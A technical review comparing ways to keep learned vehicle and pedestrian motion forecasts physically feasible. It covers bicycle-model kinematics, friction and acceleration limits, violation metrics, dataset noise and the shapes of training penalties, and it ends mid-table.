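# Keeping Learned Motion Predictions Physically Feasible: Hard Constraints, Post-hoc Filters and Learned Penalties Compared

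## What motion predictors output and why it can be impossible

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where the vehicles and people in a scene will be over the next few seconds, given where they have been and what surrounds them. Self-driving cars depend on it because planning a maneuver such as a merge requires an estimate of what nearby vehicles will do. The same problem arises at sea and in the air. Yao (2026) describes in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* how early systems projected a vehicle's current state forward with a physical model, which is reliable only for short periods, and how large collections of recorded traffic then shifted the field to models that learn motion from examples. The learned models forecast better, but many contain no physics, and some of the motion they predict is impossible for a real vehicle. Engineers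 can prevent this in several ways, which differ in their guarantees and drawbacks.

### What goes in and what comes out

A predictor is a learned model that maps observed motion and surroundings to future trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of future positions at fixed time steps, sometimes with heading and speed attached. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as

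$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

The model *f* takes observations *o* from the last $T_h$ seconds and outputs a probability distribution over the states *s* in the next $T_f$ seconds.

In a typical self-driving car, perception software turns the sensor data into a list of nearby road users, each with a type (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist) and a track of positions, headings and velocities. The predictor takes this list as input instead of the raw camera images, along with a map of lane boundaries, crosswalks and lane connections. Its output goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's own path.

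The horizon is how far into the future a prediction reaches. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset for comparing predictors, the model receives 5 seconds of history and forecasts the next 6. In the Waymo Open dataset, it receives 1.1 seconds and forecasts the next 8. Both datasets record ten positions a second, so a forecast has 60 or 80 points.

One trajectory per road user is rarely enough. A car approaching a junction may turn right or carry on, and a trajectory between the two would run into the corner of the block. Predictors therefore output several alternative trajectories, called modes, for each road user and assign each a probability. Benchmarks commonly score either the most probable mode or the best of six.

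The usual score is displacement error, the distance between predicted and recorded positions. For a forecast of *H* steps, with predicted positions $\hat{p}_h$ and recorded positions $p_h$, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat{p}_h - p_h \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_H - p_H \rVert$$

When a model predicts *K* modes, the benchmark computes the error of each and reports the smallest, as minADE and minFDE. *K* has to stay small for these scores to be informative. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, warns that a model can reach deceptively low values by producing more samples. Because only the closest mode counts, a model that predicts six modes could describe impossible motion in the other five without changing its score, although a planner may well have to take those modes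 into account.

### Perfect positions, impossible car

Neither formula includes heading, speed, or any term that links one time step to the next. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at constant speed, and a predictor that outputs ten positions per second places it alternately 10 centimeters too far forward and 10 centimeters too far back. The average displacement error is 10 centimeters, which would be an excellent score. But those positions imply an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, that switches between forward and backward at every step.

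Headings are even more prone to error. Many predictors output only the positions of a vehicle's center, and later software infers the heading from the line between successive points. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) points out that this method is sensitive to small position errors. A car moving at 1 m/s covers 10 centimeters in a 0.1-second step, so a sideways error of 10 centimeters on one point changes the inferred heading by 45 degrees.

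The other fault remains even when every predicted position is exactly right. Picture a car rounding a tight corner. Its rear wheels do not steer, so the rear axle can only roll in the direction in which the body points. The center of the car sits ahead of that axle and swings toward the inside of the turn as the body rotates, which means that it travels at an angle to the body. The angle β follows from

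$$\sin\beta = \frac{l_r}{R}$$

where $l_r$ is the distance from the center to the rear axle and *R* the radius of the center's path. With $l_r$ at 1.35 meters and a radius of 6 meters, β is about 13 degrees. Software that takes the center's direction of travel for the heading turns the whole body 13 degrees too far into the corner. A car in that pose could follow the path only if its rear wheels steered too, or slid sideways. On a car 4.5 meters long the error shifts the middle of the front bumper by half a meter, enough to matter when the planner works out whether there is room to pass. The displacement error is zero throughout.

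Girase, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, illustrate the same problem with a forecast whose positions are perfect but whose orientation no vehicle could hold while following them. In a second sketch, a physically unrealistic forecast scores better than one a car could drive because it is closer to the recorded path. To address this in evaluation, they distinguish the direction the vehicle's bounding box faces from the direction between successive positions. In a rolling car, the two can differ only by as much as the turn dictates.

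Training on recordings of real vehicles removes only some of these errors, because the training loss is usually the same distance that the benchmarks measure. The baseline that Cui and colleagues describe minimizes the distance between predicted and recorded positions, and each training step adjusts only the positions of the closest mode. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a loss applied equally to all points also gives a stronger learning signal for the distant endpoint than for the nearer points. Yao notes that sensor noise can make the recorded motion itself physically implausible, in which case a model that imitated it perfectly would reproduce the error.

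### Forecasting others and planning for oneself

Learned models predict trajectories for other road users and also propose them for the vehicle they run on, called the ego vehicle. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images into a planned path. Both kinds of trajectory are sequences of future positions and can be impossible in the same ways, but the resulting harm differs.

An infeasible forecast misleads the planner. If the forecast shows a truck turning more tightly than a truck can, the planner may treat the neighboring lane as free when the truck will need it. A forecast of an impossible swerve toward the ego vehicle can cause hard braking for a danger that could never arise.

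An infeasible plan cannot be followed. In the setup that Zhang and colleagues study, a controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to track the planned positions, applies the first command and then requests a new plan. If the positions include a jump the car cannot make, the car moves in a way that no part of the system planned. *PlanRL* (2026), which trains a driving policy by trial and error in simulation, checks the ego plan for feasibility to keep tracking errors from accumulating.

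Planning and forecasting also differ in what the engineer knows. The dimensions and limits of one's own car are documented, but for another car the system has to estimate the wheelbase from a tracked box, and it never observes the driver's steering or pedals. Smoothing a jagged plan only changes where the car will drive, and the new plan is good if the car gets there safely, whereas smoothing a forecast changes the prediction of what another driver will do and may make it less accurate even if it becomes physically possible.

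Prediction and planning are not fully separable in traffic, because the ego vehicle's movements alter what others do. Yao observes that treating the two as a one-way sequence is known to produce overly cautious driving.

### Feasible, lawful and safe

A trajectory is feasible if the vehicle could perform it, meaning that it satisfies a stated motion model and stated limits on quantities such as acceleration and steering. For cars, the model is usually a simplified one with one front and one rear wheel. The feasible set contains all trajectories that meet these conditions. A feasible trajectory can still leave the road, break traffic rules or be unsafe, in the narrow sense of leading to a collision, because these also depend on the map, the rules and where other road users go.

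A motion can have some of these properties and lack others. Driving through a red light at a steady 50 km/h is physically feasible but unlawful, and on an empty street at night the car may hit nothing. It is physically impossible for a car to stop from 50 km/h within a tenth of a second, even though a car that did so while keeping to its lane would break no traffic rule and might not hit anyone.

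Papers often use "feasibility" to cover several different requirements. In *FeasibleFlow* (2026), a planner for end-to-end driving, regions of high "feasibility" are those on the road and clear of other vehicles. *LAMP* (2026) uses "infeasible" for forecasts that do not fit the lane layout. *FeaXDrive* (2026) groups together impossibly sharp turns, local kinks in the path and departures from the drivable area. Readers therefore need to check which of these requirements a feasibility guarantee covers. Some work tests requirements separately. *DriveReferee* (2026) simulates how a vehicle would track a plan, then runs separate checks for whether the simulated motion leaves the drivable area and whether it causes a collision.

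Separating feasibility from legality and safety matters most for forecasts. A vehicle's own plan should be feasible, lawful and safe, but other road users are bound only by physics. *DONUT* (2025) examined 100 scenes in which even the predictor's best mode ended more than 5 meters off, and 27% contained rare real events, such as vehicles leaving the road or maneuvering illegally. A filter that deleted every unlawful forecast would also delete correct forecasts of illegal maneuvers. Feasibility also does not rule out collisions, because predictors that treat each road user separately can output two individually drivable trajectories that pass through the same spot at the same moment.

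Displacement error is also a poor proxy for safety. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compares it with human judgments of whether a plan adds danger. The two are related among the outputs of a single planner, but the relation is weaker across different planners, which are what a buyer or regulator would want to compare.

### Where to intervene, and how firmly

There are four places at which a developer can act against impossible trajectories.

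- In the training loss, the developer adds a penalty, a term that grows when a prediction breaks a limit.
- In the output layer, the network predicts controls, such as acceleration and steering angle, and a kinematic layer turns them into positions through a motion model.
- After the prediction, a correction step alters an impossible trajectory into a possible one, and if it picks the nearest member of the feasible set it is a projection.
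- Also after the prediction, a rejection filter discards whatever lies outside the feasible set, and the system uses a fallback, a simpler prediction or plan, instead.

A constraint is hard if no output can violate it, and soft if violations are only discouraged, which makes them rarer or smaller but does not eliminate them. A penalty is soft because training balances it against position error and nothing enforces it once the model is in use. A kinematic layer that clips its controls to the permitted range makes those control limits hard.

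Where a method intervenes does not always determine whether it guarantees feasibility. The racing planner in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Online Racing Line Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) checks candidate trajectories against the track bounds, the minimum turning radius and the acceleration limits, but if every candidate fails at least one check, it drives the one with the fewest violations. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines hard and soft constraints in a single correction step. Every state it returns obeys the motion model by construction, but it makes only a bounded number of adjustments to meet limits on speed or steering, so those limits may still be broken.

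A hard constraint applies only at the points where it is enforced and under the motion model it assumes. The optimizer in *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) enforces its limits at sampled points along the path. The motion can exceed them between those points, so the planner runs a second check and discards any trajectory that fails. Yu and colleagues' guarantee holds only relative to their motion model, which is itself partly learned. It does not extend to the real vehicle, and they warn against treating it as a safety certificate.

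## Setting the limits and counting violations

A developer must specify the motion model and its limits before deciding how to enforce feasibility. These choices also determine how many violations a test finds. Researchers' choices differ so much that their violation rates are seldom comparable, and under some common limits, more than a quarter of the trajectories recorded from real traffic count as impossible.

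### The kinematic bicycle model

The simplified car model with one front and one rear wheel is called the kinematic bicycle model. Both wheels roll without slipping, and only the front one steers. Cui and colleagues give the equations for the center of the car:

$$\dot x = v\cos(\psi+\beta),\qquad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta),\qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta,\qquad \dot v = a$$

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\gamma\right)$$

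A dot over a symbol means its rate of change. The state consists of the position *x*, *y*, the heading ψ (the direction in which the body points) and the speed *v*. The distances from the center to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$. The controls are the acceleration *a* and the steering angle γ of the front wheel. β is the angle between the heading and the direction of travel. To compute the state one time step later, a program multiplies each rate by the step length Δt and adds the result to the corresponding state variable. Repeating this for a sequence of controls produces a trajectory from the starting state.

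On a circle of radius *R* the heading changes at the rate *v*/*R*, which turns the third equation into the relation given earlier for the tight corner. The curvature κ is the inverse of the radius:

$$R = \frac{l_r}{\sin\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{R}$$

For a car with both axles 1.4 meters from the center and the front wheels turned 45 degrees, tan β is 0.5, β is about 27 degrees, and the turning radius is about 3.1 meters. The radius does not depend on speed, so the bicycle model allows the car to drive this circle at walking pace or at highway speed.

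### Adding friction

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a circle of 3.1 meters requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, or about 72 m/s². That is more than seven times gravity, and no tire can supply it. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) takes one times gravity as the theoretical maximum for cornering, and its planner comes close to that value on a simulated circuit. Limits on steering and acceleration therefore need a friction limit beside them:

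$$v^2\,|\kappa| \le \mu g$$

Here *g* is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between tire and road, which is near 1 on dry asphalt and far lower on ice. With μ at 1, the car in the example can use its full 45 degrees of steering only below about 5.5 m/s. At 15 m/s its tightest turn has a radius of 23 meters, which takes about 7 degrees of steering.

Braking uses the same grip as cornering. *High-Speed Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using a Simple Dynamic Model* (2017) derives the achievable accelerations by random sampling of a detailed vehicle model, and treats forward and sideways acceleration as one joint region instead of two separate ranges. The simplest version of such a region is a circle:

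$$\sqrt{a^2 + (v^2\kappa)^2} \le \mu g$$

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt has about 5.7 m/s² left for cornering.

The bicycle model becomes inaccurate well before the tires lose their grip, so *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) keeps sideways acceleration below 0.5 μg. The figure comes from comparing the steering angle that a detailed model needs to follow a curve with the angle that the bicycle model calculates. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) credits the criterion to Polack, Altché, d'Andréa-Novel and de La Fortelle. On dry asphalt it amounts to 4.9 m/s². A car can corner harder than that, but its tires then slip enough to make the model's steering angle wrong. The criterion is suitable for keeping a planner within the range where its model is valid, but it would exclude some emergency swerves if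 used as a limit on what other drivers can do.

### Measures in use

Girase and colleagues define four violations, with thresholds that they chose by studying a midsize SUV:

- curvature above 0.3 per meter, which means a radius below 3.3 meters
- sideways speed above 1 m/s, measured at right angles to the direction the bounding box faces
- centripetal acceleration above 10 m/s², measured at right angles to the direction of travel
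- acceleration along the direction of travel below −12 or above 8 m/s²

The centripetal threshold is in effect a friction limit for a dry road. Because braking and cornering are tested separately, a forecast can pass while braking at 12 m/s² and cornering at 10 m/s² simultaneously, a combined acceleration of 15.6 m/s², or about 1.6 times gravity. Omitting the centripetal test has a larger effect. A model that caps only curvature and forward acceleration can still predict a turn at 15 m/s that requires 67 m/s² of centripetal acceleration. Girase and colleagues' own predictor has only those two caps, and 8 to 9% of its trajectories exceed the centripetal threshold.

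The printed formula for curvature, 2 sin Δh/Δp, gives about twice the true value on a gentle bend. If the heading changes by Δh along an arc between two points a distance Δp apart, the exact curvature is 2 sin(Δh/2)/Δp. The sideways speed depends on which point of the car the trajectory describes. A rolling car has no sideways speed at the rear axle, but at the center it has *v* sin β. A car that takes a 6-meter radius at 5 m/s has a sideways speed of about 1.2 m/s at its center and would fail the sideways-speed test, although the maneuver needs only 4.2 m/s² of grip.

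Cui and colleagues test only the turning radius. They count a trajectory as infeasible if its radius at any point is below the minimum for that category of vehicle, which they calculate from the maximum steering angle and the vehicle's length. For a midsize sedan, the minimum is around 3 meters. Any straight trajectory passes this test, including every constant-velocity forecast and even a forecast that stops instantly from 50 km/h. A low violation rate therefore means little unless the position error is reported with it.

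Yu and colleagues report the share of time steps that break a limit and, separately, the average size of the excess on those steps. They also use a dynamics residual, which measures how far a predicted state lies from the one that the motion model would produce:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, u_t) \rVert$$

Here *s* is the state (position, heading and speed), *f* advances the motion model by one step, and $u_t$ is the control inferred from the two states. The residual detects contradictions that limits miss, such as a car that slides sideways while its speed and heading look normal. It can also be zero when a limit is broken, as with a trajectory generated with 80 degrees of steering, which exceeds the steering limit throughout. The residual and the average excess each combine meters, radians and meters per second into one number, so they are comparable only between methods scored with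 the same formula. Recorded trajectories also have nonzero residuals.

An evaluation can also do without thresholds. Cui and colleagues compared the distributions of predicted and recorded accelerations and turning rates using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. This shows whether predicted motion is typical as well as physically possible, but a predictor also scores better if it reproduces noise in the recordings.

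### Recovering controls from positions

If a trajectory contains only positions, the test has to calculate the acceleration and steering angle. The distance between two successive points, divided by the time step, gives the speed, and the line between them gives the direction of travel. The changes in speed and direction from one step to the next, divided by the time step, give the acceleration and turning rate. Dividing the turning rate by the speed gives the curvature, and solving the bicycle equations backward then gives the steering angle. If the trajectory already includes heading and speed, one round of differencing is enough.

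Each round amplifies errors. Along a single axis, the acceleration at step *t* is

$$a_t = \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Suppose each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The variances of the three terms add up to 6σ², so the acceleration has an error of

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}$$

Position errors of 0.05 meters produce errors in the calculated acceleration of about 12 m/s² at steps of 0.1 seconds and 3 m/s² at steps of 0.2 seconds. At the shorter step, a car driving at constant speed would appear to accelerate or brake harder than 8 m/s² about half the time.

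Errors of this size are realistic. The large public datasets do not include estimates of their measurement errors, so Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, estimated them by fitting smooth curves to the recorded tracks and modeling the remaining scatter as noise. For vehicles around the recording car, the part of the error that is equal in all directions has a standard deviation of 0.161 meters in Argoverse 1, 0.044 in Argoverse 2 and 0.017 in Waymo. A further error along the line of sight grows with distance. In Argoverse 2, it is 0.062 meters for a vehicle 20 meters away. The recording car's own position is more accurate, with errors of 0.008 to 0.024 meters, because it comes from satellite positioning and motion sensors.

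The formula nevertheless overestimates how many recorded steps exceed the acceleration limits. At the noise level of Argoverse 2, independent errors would put nearly half of all steps above 8 m/s². *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm et al., 2025) found only 0.6% of recorded steps outside its acceleration limits. The likely reason is that tracking software smooths the positions, so neighboring errors are similar and largely cancel when subtracted.

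Timing errors have a similar effect. Yao and colleagues found that almost 23% of the tracks in Argoverse 1 deviate from the nominal rate of ten positions a second, and that tracks labeled as 5 seconds long last from 4.81 to 25.64 seconds. Software that assumes a constant 0.1 seconds between positions would overstate speeds in the longest track about fivefold and accelerations about 26-fold. Calculating both from the recorded timestamps avoids this error.

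Doubling the time step divides the acceleration error from noise by four, but it also blurs brief events. The alternative is to smooth the track before differencing. Yao uses a Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, which runs through the track forward and then backward so that each estimate draws on earlier and later observations. He discards a track if the smoothed position is more than 2 meters from the recorded one or if the smoothed acceleration is outside fixed limits. In Argoverse 2, this removes 0.86% of 5-second vehicle tracks. Baden and colleagues found accelerations beyond their limits in 11.0% of the dataset's 6-second trajectories. The two counts use different limits and include different road users, but smoothing probably explains most of the gap.

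Smoothing can remove the faults that a predictor is being tested for. A fair comparison has to process recordings and predictions in the same way.

### Why recordings fail the test

Baden and colleagues applied limits of ±8 m/s² on acceleration and 0.3 per meter on curvature to the vehicles in Argoverse 2, with separate limits for pedestrians. In the recorded data, 9.3% of steps and 27.0% of trajectories broke at least one limit. The largest recorded acceleration was 202 m/s² for a vehicle and 31 m/s² for a pedestrian. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset and the same nominal limits for vehicles, and found violations in 10.0% of steps and 28.9% of trajectories. They also report visible inaccuracies in the dataset's velocities and headings. Their count may be slightly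 higher because it left out pedestrians, who make up 6% of the road users scored, but this is a guess.

Nearly all of these violations must be measurement errors, since the vehicles did drive the paths in question. The counts for acceleration and curvature point to different causes:

| Limit broken in the recordings | Share of steps | Share of trajectories | Steps affected per failing trajectory (of 60) |
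|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.6% | 11.0% | about 3 |
| Curvature | 8.7% | 23.6% | about 22 |

The percentages come from Baden and colleagues, and the last column is derived from them. Acceleration violations are isolated spikes, while curvature violations last for a third of the trajectory or more, as one would expect from vehicles that are barely moving.

Curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance traveled, and for a stopped car that distance is close to zero. If a parked car's recorded position drifts by 1 centimeter while its heading jitters by 1 degree, the computed curvature is about 1.7 per meter, nearly six times the limit. At 15 m/s, the same jitter over one step of 0.1 seconds gives 0.01 per meter. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the infeasible forecasts of their unconstrained models to slow or stopping vehicles. Yu and colleagues found that some uncorrected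 forecasts broke the steering limit, but none broke the acceleration limit.

How a study treats stationary vehicles can therefore determine its violation rate. Yu and colleagues used inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections, and excluded every window in which the vehicle moved 0.5 meters or less during the 3-second horizon, which left 6,681 of 54,465 test windows. Including stationary vehicles can raise the rate if their forecasts jitter, or lower it if the forecasts repeat the same point, because each of those forecasts counts as a pass.

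Excluding slow vehicles would miss real faults, such as a forecast in which a car pivots on the spot. One remedy is to measure curvature between points a fixed distance apart rather than a fixed time apart. For points a distance *d* apart, position errors of σ cause a curvature error of about √6 σ/*d*². With position errors of 0.05 meters, the curvature error is 12 per meter for a car moving at 1 m/s and sampled every 0.1 seconds, which puts the points 0.1 meters apart, but only 0.03 per meter if the points are 2 meters apart. The test then flags a violation only if the heading changes substantially over an appreciable distance.

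In contrast to the Argoverse 2 results, Girase and colleagues report that no recorded trajectory in their data breaks any of their four limits. They left out parked vehicles, and the public dataset they used, nuScenes, labels positions only every half second, so position errors of 0.05 meters cause an acceleration error of only 0.5 m/s². They also made sure the recordings satisfied the thresholds, so the zero count results partly from how they set up the test.

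Some dataset builders now screen for impossible motion before release. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a dataset of driving videos, estimates the recording car's path from the footage, and errors in camera calibration or depth can make this path erratic. Its filter computes accelerations from three successive points, checks how abruptly they change, and removes tracks that fail. A separate check uses average speed, top speed and path length to find tracks with too little motion to be informative.

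### How the threshold and the unit of counting change the result

When noise causes most of the violations, a slight change in the threshold can change the violation rate severalfold. For example, consider a car moving at constant speed, with independent position errors of 0.05 meters and steps of 0.2 seconds. Its apparent acceleration exceeds 10 m/s² in 0.1% of steps, 8 m/s² in 0.9% and 6 m/s² in 5%. Published work has used all three thresholds for vehicles.

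Counting whole trajectories raises the figure further, because a 6-second trajectory at this step length contains 28 acceleration values. A rate of 0.9% per step corresponds to roughly a fifth of trajectories. Longer trajectories therefore fail more often, even if the predictor is no worse at each step. The count per trajectory is still the relevant one for a planner that needs the entire path to be drivable. The count per step shows whether violations are isolated or persistent, as in the recordings above. Neither count distinguishes an acceleration of 8.1 m/s² from one of 202 m/s², so a report should also give the size of the excess.

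Invalid data can affect the violation count more than all of this. In their 2022 analysis, Yao and colleagues used a smoother to identify outliers and counted 19.45% of Waymo's 5-second vehicle tracks. Most were tracks of vehicles that had left sensor range and whose positions had reset to zero. Waymo already flags these points as invalid, and when Yao left them out in his dissertation, the figure fell to 0.05%.

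### Limits for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians

Published limits differ considerably, partly because they serve different purposes.

| Source | Road users | Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Vehicles | −8 to 8 | Steering up to 45° |
| Girase and colleagues | Vehicles | −12 to 8 | Curvature 0.3 per meter, centripetal acceleration 10 m/s², sideways speed 1 m/s |
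| Baden and colleagues | Vehicles | −8 to 8 | Curvature 0.3 per meter |
| Yu and colleagues | Cars, trucks, buses | −8 to 4 | Steering up to 29°, speed 0 to 22 m/s |
| Yao | Vehicles | −10 to 6 | None |
| Yao | Cyclists | −4 to 2 | None |
| Yao | Pedestrians | −3 to 2 | None |
| Baden and colleagues | Pedestrians | −8 to 8, on each axis | Speed up to 10 m/s |

For cars, the steering limits are the most inconsistent. With axles 2.7 meters apart, 29 degrees of steering gives a minimum radius of about 5 meters at the rear axle, whereas Cui and colleagues' limits allow 3.1 meters at the center. Manufacturers typically quote turning circles 10 to 12 meters across for the outer front wheel, which means a radius of about 4 meters at the center of the car. The 29-degree limit would therefore reject some real parking maneuvers, and Cui and colleagues' limits would accept some impossible turns. Yu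 and colleagues say they set their limits by hand to reasonable values. Their speed range suits the city intersections they studied but would reject ordinary highway driving, and its lower bound of zero rules out reversing.

Trucks need their own values, which the table does not include. Yu and colleagues apply one set of limits to cars, trucks and buses. An acceleration of 8 m/s² takes a vehicle from standstill to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds, so a test with this threshold would accept forecasts that no loaded truck could match. The distance between the axles also matters, because at a given steering angle the turning radius is proportional to it. Yu and colleagues' model estimates this distance from the vehicle's outer dimensions, type and location. The longest estimate across three training runs was 3.3 meters, but 5 or 6 meters is common for buses and large trucks. The bicycle model describes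 a single rigid body, so a semitrailer needs a different model with a joint between tractor and trailer.

Yao found little research on typical accelerations for cyclists and chose his range from the motion he saw in the datasets. The car limit on curvature is too strict for bicycles, which have only about a meter between their axles and can turn within a radius of roughly a meter at low speed. A limit of 0.3 per meter would require a radius of more than three meters. Baden and colleagues represent both cyclists and vehicles with a unicycle model, in which a point always moves in the direction it faces and the controls are its acceleration and turning rate. This model avoids the need to estimate axle distances.

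Pedestrians can step sideways and turn on the spot, so a model built for wheeled vehicles fits them poorly. Baden and colleagues tested three motion models by fitting each one to the recorded pedestrian tracks in Argoverse 2 as closely as its limits allowed. The unicycle model missed the recorded positions by 0.52 meters on average and by 1.14 meters at the end. A single integrator, which sets the walking velocity directly, reproduced the tracks exactly, but only because it lets a person change velocity instantly. They chose a double integrator, which sets the acceleration along two axes. It came within a fraction of a millimeter of the recorded positions and still limits how abruptly someone can start or stop.

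The two acceleration ranges for pedestrians differ because Yao was cleaning data and Baden and colleagues were constraining predictions. Yao based his pedestrian thresholds, like his cyclist thresholds, on the motion in the datasets. A filter that is too strict discards some training data, but the same limits in a predictor would rule out a person bolting into the road, since a sprint start exceeds 2 m/s². Limits on forecasts of other road users should therefore cover what the most capable member of each class can do, while limits on one's own vehicle can be as tight as its specifications and passenger comfort require.

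A practical way to check any set of limits is to replay recordings through the motion model, as Baden and colleagues did for pedestrians. Across all road users in Argoverse 2, their replayed trajectories were off by an average of 0.21 meters overall and 0.57 meters at the end, and 2.2% ended more than 2 meters off. They treat these values as the lowest error that a predictor obeying the limits can reach. However, the replay picks the best control for each step without looking ahead, so it can be left with the wrong speed or heading after a noisy stretch. A search over the whole trajectory could follow the recordings more closely, so the unavoidable average error is probably smaller than 0.21 meters.

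## Penalizing violations during training

To penalize impossible forecasts, a developer measures how far each one exceeds a limit and adds the result to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + w\,L_{\text{penalty}}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is usually the distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories, and the weight *w* sets how much a violation counts relative to position error. The penalty is applied only during training, so it adds no step when the trained network makes predictions.

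Unconstrained predictors often break the limits. Abouelazm and colleagues tested one such predictor, HPTR, on Argoverse 2 and found violations in 15.6% of its predicted steps and 89.1% of its trajectories. They attribute this to the network replicating noise in the recordings. But only 28.9% of the recorded trajectories failed the same test, so that cannot be the whole explanation, and the network probably adds jitter of its own.

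A penalty needs no recorded target, so it can also improve the modes that the ordinary loss neglects. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) applies its penalty to all six modes.

### Value and gradient

Training adjusts each network parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, so even a large penalty has no effect on training if its gradient is zero. For an acceleration limit, let the excess *e* be the size of the predicted acceleration minus the limit, which is negative when the predicted acceleration is below the limit.

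| Shape | Penalty | Slope within the limit | Slope beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if *e* > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, *e*) | 0 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, *e*)² | 0 | 2*e* |
| Logarithmic barrier | −log(−*e*) | −1/*e*, which grows without bound near the limit | Undefined |

The hinge penalty corrects small and large violations equally strongly. The squared hinge corrects large violations more strongly, but its slope shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the limit. The barrier penalty acts before a violation occurs but is undefined after one, so it can't be used with a network whose initial predictions are infeasible.

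Some planners use variants of these penalties. *DriveAnchor* (2026) penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with a squared hinge. For speed, acceleration and curvature, it uses an S-shaped function that is zero up to the limit and levels off at 0.5. With acceleration in m/s², its slope is 0.25 just past the limit but only 0.007 at 5 m/s² above it. This flattening prevents a few extreme predictions from dominating training, but it also leaves them almost uncorrected. *ReflectDrive-2* (2026) avoids the undefined region of the barrier by applying a logarithm to probabilities. Its planner assigns each grid cell a probability *p*, and the penalty is −log(1 − *p*) times a weight that depends on where the cell lies relative to the drivable area. The slope rises from 1 to 10 times that weight as *p* goes from 0 to 0.9, so confident mistakes receive the strongest correction.

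### A penalty without a gradient

An early penalty on infeasible vehicle forecasts has the step shape. Li, Ma and Tomizuka (2019), in *Conditional Generative Neural System for Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, calculate accelerations *a* and curvatures κ from the predicted positions and add this loss, written here for one trajectory:

$$L_F = \alpha_1 \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{sgn}(|a_t| - a_{\max})\bigr) + \alpha_2 \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{sgn}(|\kappa_t| - \kappa_{\max})\bigr)$$

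The sign function sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Each sum counts the steps that exceed a limit, and with both weights α at 1,000, each violation adds 1,000 to the penalty. If the limit is 8 m/s², an acceleration of 8.1 m/s² adds as much as one of 80 m/s². A small change to the prediction leaves the count unchanged except exactly at the limit, so the penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training with this penalty would therefore adjust the network exactly as training without it, whatever the values of α.

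Li and colleagues call the function differentiable, and their software may have used a smoothed version of the printed formula. Their results do not settle this, because they include displacement errors but no violation rates, and the comparison of model variants never removes this loss alone.

A hinge would replace sgn(|*a*| − *a*<sub>max</sub>) with |*a*| − *a*<sub>max</sub>, so each violating step would contribute a gradient that pushes its acceleration toward the limit. The penalty weights would also have to change. With a weight of 1,000, an excess of 0.1 m/s² on a single step would add 100 to the loss. Li and colleagues give squared position error a weight of 5, so a position error of 4.5 meters at one point would add about the same amount. The network would lose a great deal of accuracy in removing trivial violations.

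Newer papers also use step-shaped penalties. *MAP* (2025), an end-to-end planner, gives an off-road loss that counts the trajectory steps in undrivable regions. *DRIFT* (2026) applies a constant penalty to every point outside the road and relies on the imitation loss to pull those points back toward the expert's path. It adds a distance-based penalty for points inside the road but close to its edge. The paper describes the term as a regularizer, not a safety guarantee.

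A count of violations can influence training if it multiplies another loss. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) multiplies the position loss by one plus a measure of how often predictions leave the map, which gives scenes with many departures more weight in training. The loss still corrects predictions toward the recorded trajectory rather than the nearest feasible one.

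### A noisy target of 10 and a limit of 8

The effect of each shape is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the recording implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², perhaps because of noise, and the limit is 8. The data loss is the squared distance from 10. With a squared hinge, training minimizes

$$(a-10)^2 + w\,\max(0,\,a-8)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{10 + 8w}{1 + w}$$

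A weight of 9 leaves an acceleration of 8.2, and no finite weight brings it down to 8. This is because the penalty's slope is almost zero near the limit, while the data loss still has a slope of 4 in the other direction.

A linear hinge keeps its slope all the way to the limit, so the solution is 10 − *w*/2 for weights up to 4 and exactly 8 for larger weights.

| Penalty | Weight | Resulting acceleration (m/s²) |
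|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Squared hinge | 1 | 9 |
| Squared hinge | 9 | 8.2 |
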